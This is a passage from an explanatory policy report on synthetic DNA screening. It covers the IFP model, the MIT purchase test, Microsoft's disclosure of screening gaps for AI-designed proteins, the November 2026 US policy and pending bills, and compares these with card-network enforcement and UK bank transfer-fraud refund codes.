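IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This is an odd comparison for a model in which 20% coverage achieves almost nothing. LoJack worked at such low coverage because it led police to the thief. A DNA company that only refuses an order doesn't lead police to the buyer, and the IGSC's founders promised only that they might report such an order. If the comparison holds, it supports compulsory reporting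 more strongly than it supports any particular level of coverage.

The IFP target and the IGSC's claim both use the figure 80%, but they measure different things. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, while the IGSC's figure is a share of capacity. Fewer than a fifth of the 200 gene-length providers are IGSC members. The share of companies that screen may be much higher if many non-members also do so, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

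Both sides want compulsory screening, so they disagree mainly about how much an incomplete law would help. The United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of gene-length providers. The IFP view is that mandates in those three places would achieve most of what is needed, while the weakest-link view is that a determined buyer would go to one of the other 30% of providers.

Staff at Sentinel Bio built the model and wrote the paper. Sentinel Bio funds the SBRC and other projects that the paper recommends, and a finding that partial coverage is worthwhile makes its programme look more achievable. The appendix describes the model's steps in words, but the model itself is available only on request from Sentinel Bio. Until outsiders have tested its assumptions, the overall pattern of the results is more believable than the exact percentages.

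### Should anyone publish who screens?

The IFP paper opposes public lists of companies that screen, because its argument depends on buyers not knowing which companies do. Such a list would reward careful companies, but it would also show a bad actor which ones to avoid. The paper favors national laws, because a buyer would then have to assume that any company in the country might screen, even if some were breaking the law.

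By contrast, EBRC recommended in 2025 that a third party maintain a public list of companies that had attested to screening, like the one then kept by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so that researchers could find an approved supplier. Beal and Alexanian, who counted 19 organisations that had publicly attested to screening, go further and propose public certification, which companies could use to win customers.

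The IFP paper does not weigh the drawbacks of secrecy. Secrecy lets careless companies hide, as King and Lenox described in the chemical industry, and it protects poor results from scrutiny. The paper cites three unpublished studies as evidence that screening is inadequate, and readers can't check them. Secrecy could also weaken the incentive to screen. In the paper's own German example, a company improved its screening because customers wanted to buy from a provider that screened, and customers can't do that unless they can find out which providers do.

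## Who found the failures in DNA screening, and what changed as a result?

Outsiders found most of the failures that have become public. Journalists exposed failures at suppliers in 2005 and 2006, and university researchers did so in 2024. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft disclosed a weakness in the screening software itself, which it had found about two years earlier. Software makers fixed most of that weakness before the team published. Changing how companies behave has taken much longer. The US government did not adopt a policy to test companies until November 2026, and the policy covers only buyers who take federal research money.

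### The university test

In May 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested were willing to supply DNA that could be seriously misused, according to Epstein and colleagues. They add that twelve of the companies were IGSC members. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

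The objection has some force. The IGSC's protocol allows a company to supply even hazardous DNA to a recognised research institution, and MIT is one, so the test doesn't show how many of the 36 would have sold the same DNA to a stranger. But if the members followed the protocol correctly, the weakness was in the protocol or in the government guidance behind it. The IGSC issued a new version of the protocol that September. Epstein and colleagues say the new version was meant to match new government policy, and do not connect it with the test.

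Two other researchers, Kane and Parker, interviewed 18 companies at about the same time. They found that the sensitivity of the checks varied between companies, as did the effort companies put into evaluating them. They blamed the lack of standardised oversight.

The IFP paper cites three unpublished studies and says they support the general conclusion that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. Its writers worked on one of the studies with EBRC and reviewed the evidence from the other two, which date from 2023 and 2024. They say the studies remain unpublished because publication would disclose specific vulnerabilities and help a buyer work out which companies screen.

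Neither reason clearly rules out publishing only a total, as the MIT researchers did, though a high failure rate might encourage someone to try to get past screening. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan for tests of this kind. Companies, law enforcement and security agencies help decide what to test, and a team then places orders through the normal channels. Afterwards, EBRC uses an anonymised report to brief those concerned. The team also invents the customers, which would answer the IGSC's main objection to the MIT study.

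The IFP paper also says that its writers had a fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their shared office in 2025 and that nobody asked them any questions. Like the Guardian's purchase 19 years earlier, this is one result from one supplier.

### How Microsoft's team disclosed its finding

In October 2025, scientists from Microsoft, DNA companies, software makers and research organisations reported that AI could help people design harmful proteins that some screening tools would miss. Some experts called this the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that attackers could use before a fix exists. Security researchers who find such a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish after it is fixed.

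Microsoft describes two years of unpublicised work to find weaknesses in DNA screening and design repairs, which it has since shared with organisations around the world. *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the researchers first told industry groups in confidence, and that some software makers then patched or rebuilt their systems. In a second test, the repaired software flagged all but 3% of the dangerous sequences.

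The team also restricted access to the most sensitive details. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that one aim was to create a framework for sharing sensitive data while managing the risks. But scientists without access can't fully check the work.

The 3% is a share of test sequences, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous orders get past a company in practice. Some of the designs might not have worked. The IFP paper describes laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. In June 2026 the paper therefore treated AI-designed sequences as a less pressing problem than companies that don't screen at all.

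Their employer, Sentinel Bio, sounded more worried by November. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote that because of newer AI agents, many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further patches. If so, the 2025 repair was the first of many, and someone will have to keep looking for weaknesses and paying to fix them.

The industry received this study far better than the MIT one, probably in part because the flaw was in software, which its makers could update without anyone admitting to a bad sale. Companies had also taken part from the start, which probably helped, and James Diggans, who chairs the IGSC's board, was a co-author. Testers who want quick repairs have good reason to involve the industry early, but doing so gives it more influence over what they test and what the public learns.

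### Patterns that no single company can see

A DNA company sees only its own orders, so if it turns a customer away, the next company that customer tries doesn't know.

George Church wanted a clearing house to close this gap. In 2026 staff at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, made a more detailed proposal in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. They want a "safe harbor" network, in which companies that share information under agreed rules are protected from liability or penalties for doing so. US airlines already share safety data in this way to find hazards that no single airline would notice.

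DNA companies would send details of orders and customers to the network. Analysts would look for suspicious patterns, in real time if possible, and alert the companies. They could also estimate how often such patterns occur, which nobody knows yet, and find commonly sold sequences that companies classify differently.

There are several obstacles:

- **Antitrust.** DNA companies compete for the same customers, and competition law limits what competitors may tell one another. If several of them refused a customer because of a shared warning, it could look like an illegal boycott.
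- **Liability.** A customer might sue over a false report, or over the leak of a sequence that was a trade secret. A company might also worry that its own data would show it had filled an order it should have refused.
- **Participation.** The network needs most companies to join, but each would hand over commercially valuable data for a benefit that goes largely to others. The MITRE staff think a voluntary network would need strong incentives, while companies would join a compulsory one to avoid penalties or lost business.

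The MITRE staff would reduce the first two risks by collecting as little data as possible and protecting it with privacy technology and strict agreements. These measures would make companies more willing to share, but only a law can give firm protection from lawsuits.

Mistrust between the United States and China can also inhibit the sharing of information about suspicious customers, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. About a third of the world's gene-length providers are in China, so an American information-sharing network would probably miss much of the market.

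### From voluntary guidance to self-attestation

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on how companies should screen in October 2010, through the Department of Health and Human Services. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies were already meeting. Others asked the government for a database of dangerous sequences, but officials declined because they thought it was not yet technically feasible.

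Most companies seem to have followed the guidance anyway. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research body, found widespread voluntary compliance in 2015. It also noted that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of US customers. If the government told those scientists to buy only from companies that screened, companies would have a strong reason to comply. A government advisory board had recommended this purchasing rule in 2006.

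The White House adopted the idea in 2024. Its framework, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from companies that screen. But a company could qualify by attesting to its own compliance, either on its website or to a customer who asked. The executive order behind the framework had told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests and the standards institute NIST to write technical specifications. Neither had done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to IFP, independent tests later found that some companies that claimed to screen were not screening well enough.

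The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework by August. They missed that deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, some academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which guidelines still applied.

### The November 2026 policy, step by step

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* is a guide to the policy from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security non-profit. CITI Program, a research training provider, has also published a guide, titled *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

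Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish a list of these suppliers.

To get on the list, a supplier must send the orders the policy covers to a NIST-verified screener, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

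NIST will write the standards and maintain the official list of sequences of concern, which companies have wanted for 20 years. It will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get things past them. The testing is the largest change from 2024, because officials will be able to measure a company's catch rate instead of relying on its word.

Reporting also becomes stricter. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve. Under the old guidance, a company that wanted to avoid trouble with a customer could refuse an order without telling anyone.

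The penalties fall mainly on buyers. Those who breach the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole university. Compliance also comes under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Suppliers have a commercial reason to comply because they can't sell to federally funded laboratories unless they are on the list.

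The government will phase in these rules over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Until then, nobody can say how well the tests work or how many suppliers pass.

The public list goes against the IFP paper, which argued that dangerous buyers should not know which companies screen. But a research group can't follow the rule unless it knows which companies it may buy from. The list also reveals less than it might seem to, because unlisted companies may still screen. Sentinel Bio nevertheless welcomed the policy as a big step.

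### What the policy leaves open

NSTM-6 does not cover private buyers. It encourages suppliers to screen every order, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A supplier with both federal and private customers may well screen every order, if only because one system is simpler than two, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. Mehta and Hopkins list pharmaceutical companies and contract research firms among the main buyers of synthetic DNA, which means many purchases could fall outside the policy.

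Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT researchers behind the 2024 test, welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but noted that it covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes companies will extend the checks to everyone, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

Another weakness is that NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and run tests within a year, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, now at Stanford, told Science that this funding is uncertain. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the policy or accept companies' own word for longer, and either way there would be no independent check, as in 2024.

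The rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

A future president could also revoke NSTM-6, as Trump did with the order behind the previous framework. A company deciding whether to pay for better screening has to consider whether the requirement will last.

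### The bills in Congress and the EU proposal

Only legislation can cover the whole market, and Congress has two bills before it. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. It would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year, and it includes a system for detecting suspicious patterns across companies, much as MITRE proposes. A company that failed an audit or test would get time to fix the problem before facing a penalty. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and has gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

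The European Commission proposed its own mandate in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act. The table compares it with the American policy and the Senate bill.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 | EU Biotech Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and companies that want to supply them | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
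| How officials check | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits, with tests at random intervals | Audits by member states, based on risk |
| Largest stated penalty | Five years without federal funding | $750,000 for a company | 5% of annual global revenue |
| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted, with full effect in October 2027 | In committee | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |

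The European penalty would exceed the Senate bill's $750,000 maximum for any company with annual revenue above $15 million. A big supplier might be able to afford $750,000, so losing its certification could matter more.

NTI wants Congress to combine the two American bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Mehta and Hopkins warn that disputes between parties and committees can stop even bipartisan bills. They also think a law for the whole US market could affect roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell there.

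### Why large companies want a law

The large DNA companies have repeatedly asked for regulation, which is unusual for an industry, partly so that their competitors have to bear the same costs. A DNA provider argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* for national standards, oversight and consequences for companies that ignore them. Epstein and colleagues give two more reasons for companies to want regulation. A company that follows an official standard has some protection if a customer later misuses its DNA, and a disaster caused by one supplier would damage the market for all of them.

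An open letter of 3 June 2026, printed in full in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories, alongside Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The signatories called the evidence on AI and present biological threats "genuinely mixed", but argued that the case for screening does not depend on it. Signing was easy for the AI executives because other companies would do most of the screening.

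Large companies may also like regulation because it hurts small ones. Suppose compliance costs every supplier $100,000 a year. That is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells $50 million of DNA a year, but 10% for one that sells $1 million. Mehta and Hopkins think rules could entrench incumbents in this way. They propose a competitive market in screening services, built on public NIST standards, so that small suppliers can buy their checks instead of developing them. They also warn that requiring outside screening too quickly could constrict the market. NSTM-6 runs some risk of this because suppliers will depend on however many screeners NIST has verified by October 2027.

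AEI argues the opposite, that uniform standards prevent incumbents from capturing the rules. However, it drew on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of legislation. A small supplier that expected to lose from the rules would probably have said something different. The Senate bill offers such companies some help, including technical assistance and exemptions for clearly harmless products.

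Large companies might also try to weaken the standard itself. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automated check that was faster and cheaper than the one a rival association had drafted, because it left out human experts. Critics said it was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its backers dropped it within months. The two manufacturers then helped found the IGSC, whose protocol required expert review.

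## How do card networks enforce rules on merchants who are not members?

Card networks enforce their rules on merchants through acquirers, the banks that handle merchants' card payments. A shop has no vote on Visa's or Mastercard's rules and usually no contract with either, but it can't take their cards without an acquirer, which has to make the shop comply. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can sell without joining anything. The weak point of the card system is the banks and processors, because they earn money from the merchants they are supposed to police.

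### A chain of contracts

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) opens with a chapter on "customer obligations", and the customers in question are banks and other payment firms, not shops. The rest of the chain appears in a statement by two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Ferguson and Meador (2026), in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, explain that some merchants deal with a bank directly, while most go through a payment processor that a bank has approved. The networks give the bank and the processor the same duties:

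1. Before accepting a merchant, they must find out who it is, where it is and what it sells, and check it against a list of merchants that others have cut off for misconduct.
2. Afterwards, they must watch for signs of deception. One sign is a high chargeback rate, the share of a merchant's transactions that customers dispute.
3. If the signs point to fraud, they must refuse the merchant or cut it off. If they cut it off, they must tell the networks why.

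Penalties also pass down the chain, but only as far as each contract allows. Hackers stole card data from Spec's, a chain of Texas liquor stores, and investigators found that it had not been following PCI DSS. Visa and Mastercard imposed charges, which the processor tried to recover from Spec's. According to Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*, an appeals court upheld a multimillion-dollar judgment for Spec's because of the wording of its contract, which left the processor to bear the charges.

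A merchant that does have to pay may have nobody to complain to. In 2016 a New York court held that Jetro, a wholesaler, could not sue Mastercard over charges that followed a data breach, because Jetro had no right of its own to bring the claim. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) warned that if other courts agreed, merchants would have almost no defence against unlawful charges unless their contracts with acquirers protected them. So the arrangement that lets networks govern merchants without admitting them as members also protects the networks from those merchants' claims.

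### How many companies follow PCI DSS?

The card brands enforce PCI DSS through the acquirers. Troy Leach, then chief technology officer of the council that writes the standard, told Goodspeed (2018), in *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report*, that the council was not involved in enforcing compliance.

The longest public record of compliance comes from Verizon, which sells PCI assessments and advice. Companies are supposed to meet every applicable requirement all year, and large ones have a formal assessment once a year. Verizon collects results from interim assessments held some months before the formal one. Nearly all the companies had passed a formal assessment before, so the interim results mostly measure whether they kept up their security when no certificate depended on it.

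The table gives selected years from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

| Year of assessment | Companies meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) took its headline from the 2019 figure and attributed the fall to a lack of long-term strategy and commitment from business leaders. The 2023 figure was only about half the 2019 one, but the last column suggests a less dramatic change. Between 2016 and 2023, the share of companies with a perfect score fell by about three quarters, while the average share of missing controls also fell. A single missing control rules out a perfect score, so the share of companies with perfect scores can fall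 sharply even when companies are doing slightly better on average.

The trend is also unreliable because the sample changed. In 2018, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon was adding about 400 assessments a year. The percentages in the 2024 report imply only about 65 companies for 2023 and 35 for 2022, so the 14.3% represents roughly nine companies. The data came from six assessment firms, and Verizon does not claim that the sample is representative. Verizon also suspects that preparing for a new version of the standard, which it says took effect in April 2024, distracted many companies in 2023.

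Small merchants can usually assess themselves, so the series provides little evidence about them. It does support the narrower conclusion that companies that pass their yearly assessment often no longer meet every requirement a few months later. Verizon (2015) had already found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

### Was every breached company breaking the rules?

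In *Pointer*, the blogger Dissent (2009) quoted a statement from Visa that no company had been fully compliant with PCI DSS when hackers breached it. In 2015, Verizon made the same claim about all the breaches it had studied. If true, this sounds like strong evidence for the standard.

Verizon's finding that the breached companies were all non-compliant is weaker evidence that compliance protects companies than it sounds, because most companies were non-compliant anyway. In Verizon's 2015 report, about 80% failed their interim assessment. If compliance gave no protection and hackers struck at random, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With 50 breaches, it would be almost zero. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the number of breaches, which Verizon's announcement did not give.

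The other problem is circularity. An ordinary assessor checks a sample of systems on a given day, but after a breach, investigators search the company's systems for whatever let the hackers in. They will usually find something that breaks one of the standard's many requirements. If whatever they find counts as non-compliance, hardly any breach could count against the standard.

The usual example is Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest US payment processor. Electronic Payments International reported that Heartland obtained its PCI DSS certification in April 2008 and announced a huge breach in January 2009. Visa then removed Heartland from its public list of compliant companies, but let it continue operating under strict conditions while an assessor recertified it, with two years of probation to follow. *PCI*, an essay on the security site attrition.org, argued that Visa could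 hardly suspend a compliant company and also claim that no compliant company had ever suffered a breach.

Visa's position could be consistent, since Heartland may have let its security slip after April 2008 or the assessor may have missed a fault. But in either case, a bank relying on the certificate would have been misled. Visa's own *Breach Findings for Large Merchants* (2015) lists PCI DSS validation completed before the incident as a common feature of large US breaches over the previous two years. Leach's answer, in *Council CTO on Verizon’s Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2017), was that compliance confirms a company's defences only at one moment, and that some breaches start in systems the assessor never examined.

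Verizon's better argument is that breached companies had lower than normal compliance with several of the controls. That at least compares them with other companies, though investigators examined the two groups under different conditions. A fairer test would record each company's compliance results before any breach and then see which ones were breached. The card brands could probably run this test, since they learn of both the results and the breaches.

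### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

PCI DSS protects card details from thieves, but the networks need other tools to deal with dishonest merchants. The oldest is a shared blacklist called MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), which Mastercard runs.

When an acquirer closes a merchant's account, it checks whether any of the listed reasons applies, such as fraud, excessive chargebacks or illegal transactions. If one does, the acquirer must add the merchant to MATCH, according to the payments consultant Musante (2025). The entry contains the names, addresses and tax numbers of both the business and its main owner, according to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*. Including the owner makes it harder to start again under a new name. The next acquirer searches MATCH before accepting the merchant.

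The card networks' shared list of merchants that acquirers have dropped keeps a merchant from simply moving to another acquirer that knows nothing about it. DNA companies have not solved the same problem with customers they refuse. The list is still more a warning than a ban. The FTC has had to forbid particular processors from serving listed merchants, which would be unnecessary if a listing barred them from every processor.

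A merchant listed by mistake has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to remove the entry, because no one else can. According to Stripe, an entry can be removed only if the acquirer added the merchant in error, or if the merchant was listed for breaking PCI DSS and now complies. Musante reports one improvement: the acquirer must now identify itself and tell the merchant why it was listed.

Complaints about wrong listings go back years. *MATCH list update* (2017), published in The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for people who sell payment services, warned readers that erroneous entries were losing them customers. Some merchants have sued. Dilendorf, a law firm that sells help getting off the list, cites *Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank*, in which South Dakota's highest court upheld a jury's finding that a wrongful listing on MATCH's predecessor had interfered with a restaurant's business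 relationships. The public can't search the list, so outsiders can't estimate how often merchants are wrongly listed.

Acquirers have an incentive to list too many merchants rather than too few, at least when the merchants are small. An acquirer that fails to report a bad merchant breaks the network's rules, while one that reports an honest merchant mostly harms a business it no longer serves. The incentive is reversed for a large, profitable merchant, because the acquirer can avoid deciding whether to report it by keeping the account open.

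### Visa's fraud and dispute thresholds

Visa tries to change that second incentive by charging acquirers for their merchants' bad results. Visa (2025) describes its current scheme, the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which replaced separate programmes for fraud and disputes. It covers payments made without the card present, which are mostly online. Each month Visa works out a ratio for every acquirer:

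(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

A single payment can count twice, once when the cardholder's bank reports it as fraud and again when the cardholder disputes it. Visa doesn't count some disputes that merchants settle early.

Visa classes an acquirer as "above standard" at a ratio of 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%, if it has enough cases (at least 1,500 a month in the United States and Europe). If the acquirer stays below both thresholds, Visa looks at its individual merchants. In those regions, a merchant with at least 1,500 cases a month is excessive at 1.5%, a limit Visa lowered from 2.2% in April 2026. Merchants with fewer cases are exempt from the individual test, but their fraud still counts towards the acquirer's ratio.

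*Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, lists the program's fees. Since January 2026, an acquirer classed as "above standard" has paid $4 for each fraud report or dispute. The fee is $8 if the acquirer is classed as "excessive" and the merchant's ratio is at least 0.5%, or if the merchant is classed as "excessive". Visa waives the fees the first time it identifies a company in any 12-month period.

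Suppose an acquirer handles 10 million online Visa payments a month, with 60,000 fraud reports and disputes. Its ratio is 0.6%, so it owes $240,000 for the month. If it drops a few bad merchants and cuts cases to 45,000, its ratio falls to about 0.45% and it owes nothing. The acquirer therefore has a reason to look for its worst merchants before Visa does. *Introducing VAMP*, by the Visa-owned company Verifi, says that the acquirer is accountable if one of its merchants takes on too much risk.

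Unlike FTC liability, these fees do not depend on whether the acquirer knew about the fraud. Ferguson and Meador argue that a processor should be liable under consumer protection law only if it knew, should have known or deliberately avoided knowing that a merchant was cheating people. They say that some bad merchants will get past even a careful processor, and that automatic liability for them would push processors to turn away start-ups and other unproven businesses.

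Visa's thresholds carry some of that risk too. An acquirer close to 0.5% may drop an honest merchant in a trade with many disputes, such as travel. But the fee is small compared with liability for everything a fraudster took, and acquirers below the threshold pay nothing, so Visa can probably ignore fault without doing much harm. The thresholds also depend on complaints from cardholders, which have no equivalent in DNA screening.

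### The chip-card liability shift

The networks' best-documented success was the switch to chip cards, which they achieved without inspections. Criminals used to copy the data from a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card. Chips make that much harder, but only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Banks and shops each had a reason to wait for the other, because the new cards and terminals were of little use on their own.

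On 1 October 2015, the networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud in US shops. The cardholder's bank had usually borne the loss. Under the new rule, according to PYMNTS, the merchant bore it if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read chips. The bank still paid if the shop had upgraded and the bank had not. Neither was required to upgrade.

ABA Banking Journal's *Visa* (2016) reported that merchants with chip terminals had 47% less counterfeit fraud in May 2016 than a year earlier. By March 2019, counterfeit losses at merchants that had upgraded were 87% below their September 2015 level, according to Visa (2019). The number of US merchant locations that accepted chip cards had grown from 392,000 to 3.7 million, about 80% of storefronts.

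Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell 62% across all US merchants, including those without chip terminals. The system therefore prevented a good deal of this fraud, and the 87% fall wasn't just the result of criminals moving to shops that hadn't upgraded. Visa published no comparison with a country that kept the old rule, and banks might have issued chip cards anyway. Still, the threat of paying for fraud probably contributed to the ninefold rise in locations that accept chip cards.

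The overall rate of in-person fraud fell by less, 40%, because a chip does not stop every misuse of a stolen card. Chips also do not protect purchases on websites, where the customer only types in the card's details, so thieves have focused more on online shops. In an appendix to Verizon's 2024 report, an executive of Source Defense, which sells protection against this kind of theft, cites a count by the security firm Recorded Future of 9,290 online shops infected with card-stealing code at some point in 2022.

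That count shows that online theft was common, but not how much it had grown since 2015 or how much of the growth was due to chips. Visa's current monitoring programme counts only payments made without the card present, which suggests that fraud moved towards those payments. A shop that upgraded its terminal in 2016 protected itself from one kind of fraud, but the networks needed different tools for the rest, much as banks later did for bank-transfer fraud.

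### The processor that the networks did not stop

Cliq, a Californian payment processor formerly called CardFlex, has about 75,000 merchants, according to Payments Dive. The FTC sued it in 2014, alleging that it had helped one group of merchants take $26 million in unauthorised payments. Cliq settled in 2015 and accepted a court order stricter than the networks' own rules. Among other things, the order barred it from serving merchants that were on MATCH for fraud, excessive chargebacks or illegal transactions.

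In May 2026 a federal judge found the company and two of its executives in contempt of that order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Cardflex, Inc* (2026), shows that others in the card system already knew of problems with one of Cliq's customers, Premier Health. An acquirer had put Premier Health on MATCH in April 2020 for excessive chargebacks, and Cliq processed another $593 million for it over the next four years.

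The networks' warnings were even clearer for Limitless, which sold dietary supplements. Cliq's bank passed on notices from Visa's dispute monitoring programme at least three times, and in January 2021 it told Cliq to drop the merchant immediately. Cliq begged the bank to reconsider, because Limitless and one other customer made up 20% of its business, and the bank eventually gave it until May. Limitless went onto MATCH that spring as well. Cliq still processed another $72 million for the same business by April 2024, with a dispute rate of 18.4% in one month.

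The networks' tools had detected the problem. The list contained the right names, the thresholds triggered the right alerts, and the bank gave the right order. Enforcement failed because all three depended on a processor that was making money from the merchants. The FTC also had evidence that dispute counts could not provide, including internal emails in which executives discussed the merchants' problems. According to FTC (2026), the court found that Cliq had helped merchants avoid fraud monitoring.

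Cliq argued that some of the listings were wrong. Limitless was on MATCH for illegal transactions, but Cliq blamed another payment company, which it said had accidentally sent gambling payments through the wrong account. The judge did not decide whether this was true, because the order gave Cliq no right to overrule a listing. That restriction seems sensible for a company with so much money at stake, but it would be hard on a merchant listed by mistake.

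The FTC asked for $52.9 million, the amount Cliq had processed for another customer, Target Fulfillment, after refunds and chargebacks. Cliq said it had earned only $1.58 million in revenue and less than $700,000 in profit from that customer. The judge set the sanction at $6.5 million and refused to put a receiver in charge of Cliq or ban the two executives from the industry. The penalty is several times what Cliq earned from Target Fulfillment, but it came about five years after the bank's order to drop Limitless. A processor that expected regulators to miss most such cases might still find it profitable to take such customers.

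The FTC also pursued Nuvei, a Canadian processor much larger than Cliq. In September 2026 Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle charges that it had served merchants it knew or should have known were deceiving people. The FTC says these included merchants that other processors or banks had already cut off for fraud or excessive chargebacks. It also alleges that Nuvei processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, a tech support scam. Ferguson and Meador add that Nuvei's written policies prohibited such customers and that its own staff had called the scam "very bad". No court has tested these allegations. If they are correct, Nuvei had adequate rules and information but ignored both for six years.

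## What happened when banks wrote their own codes on transfer fraud?

British banks that signed a voluntary code refunded a larger share of their customers' fraud losses than most banks that did not sign, but a victim's chance of a refund still depended heavily on the bank. The code did not make the banks where fraudsters received the money pay anything. Since October 2024 those banks have had to pay half of each refund. Losses fell by about a fifth in the first year, although some of the fraud may have moved abroad. In the United States, large banks own the transfer network Zelle and still write most of its rules on refunds.

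### Why the receiving bank had little reason to act

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account. The criminal may pose as the victim's bank, or advertise goods that do not exist. Fake sales made up 70% of cases at the largest UK banks in 2023. Cases above £10,000 made up 2% of the total but 52% of the losses.

Two banks handle each payment, and either might stop it. The sending bank knows how its customer normally behaves, while the receiving bank knows who opened the other account and what usually passes through it. The receiving account often belongs to a "mule", someone who receives and moves stolen money for criminals.

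Victims complain to the sending bank because they are its customers. The receiving bank had no customer complaining about the loss and, before 2024, generally paid nothing. Stricter checks on its own accounts would have cost it money and mostly protected other banks' customers. Card networks had dealt with a similar problem by making whichever side had not upgraded to chips pay for counterfeit fraud, but bank transfers had no such rule.

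### The code of 2019

The Contingent Reimbursement Model Code set standards for preventing transfer fraud and refunding victims. Many major banks signed it, and by 2022 it covered about 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

The PSR began publishing results for named banks in October 2023. The table gives some 2023 figures from its *Authorised push payment (APP) scams performance report* (2024).

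| Banking group | Signed the code? | Share of losses refunded | Losses per £1 million sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Yes | 87% | £219 |
| Barclays | Yes | 72% | £135 |
| Lloyds | Yes | 55% | £228 |
| Metro Bank | Yes | 46% | £266 |
| TSB | No | 88% | £266 |
| Monzo | No | 17% | £213 |
| Danske Bank | No | 13% | £44 |
| AIB | No | 9% | £38 |

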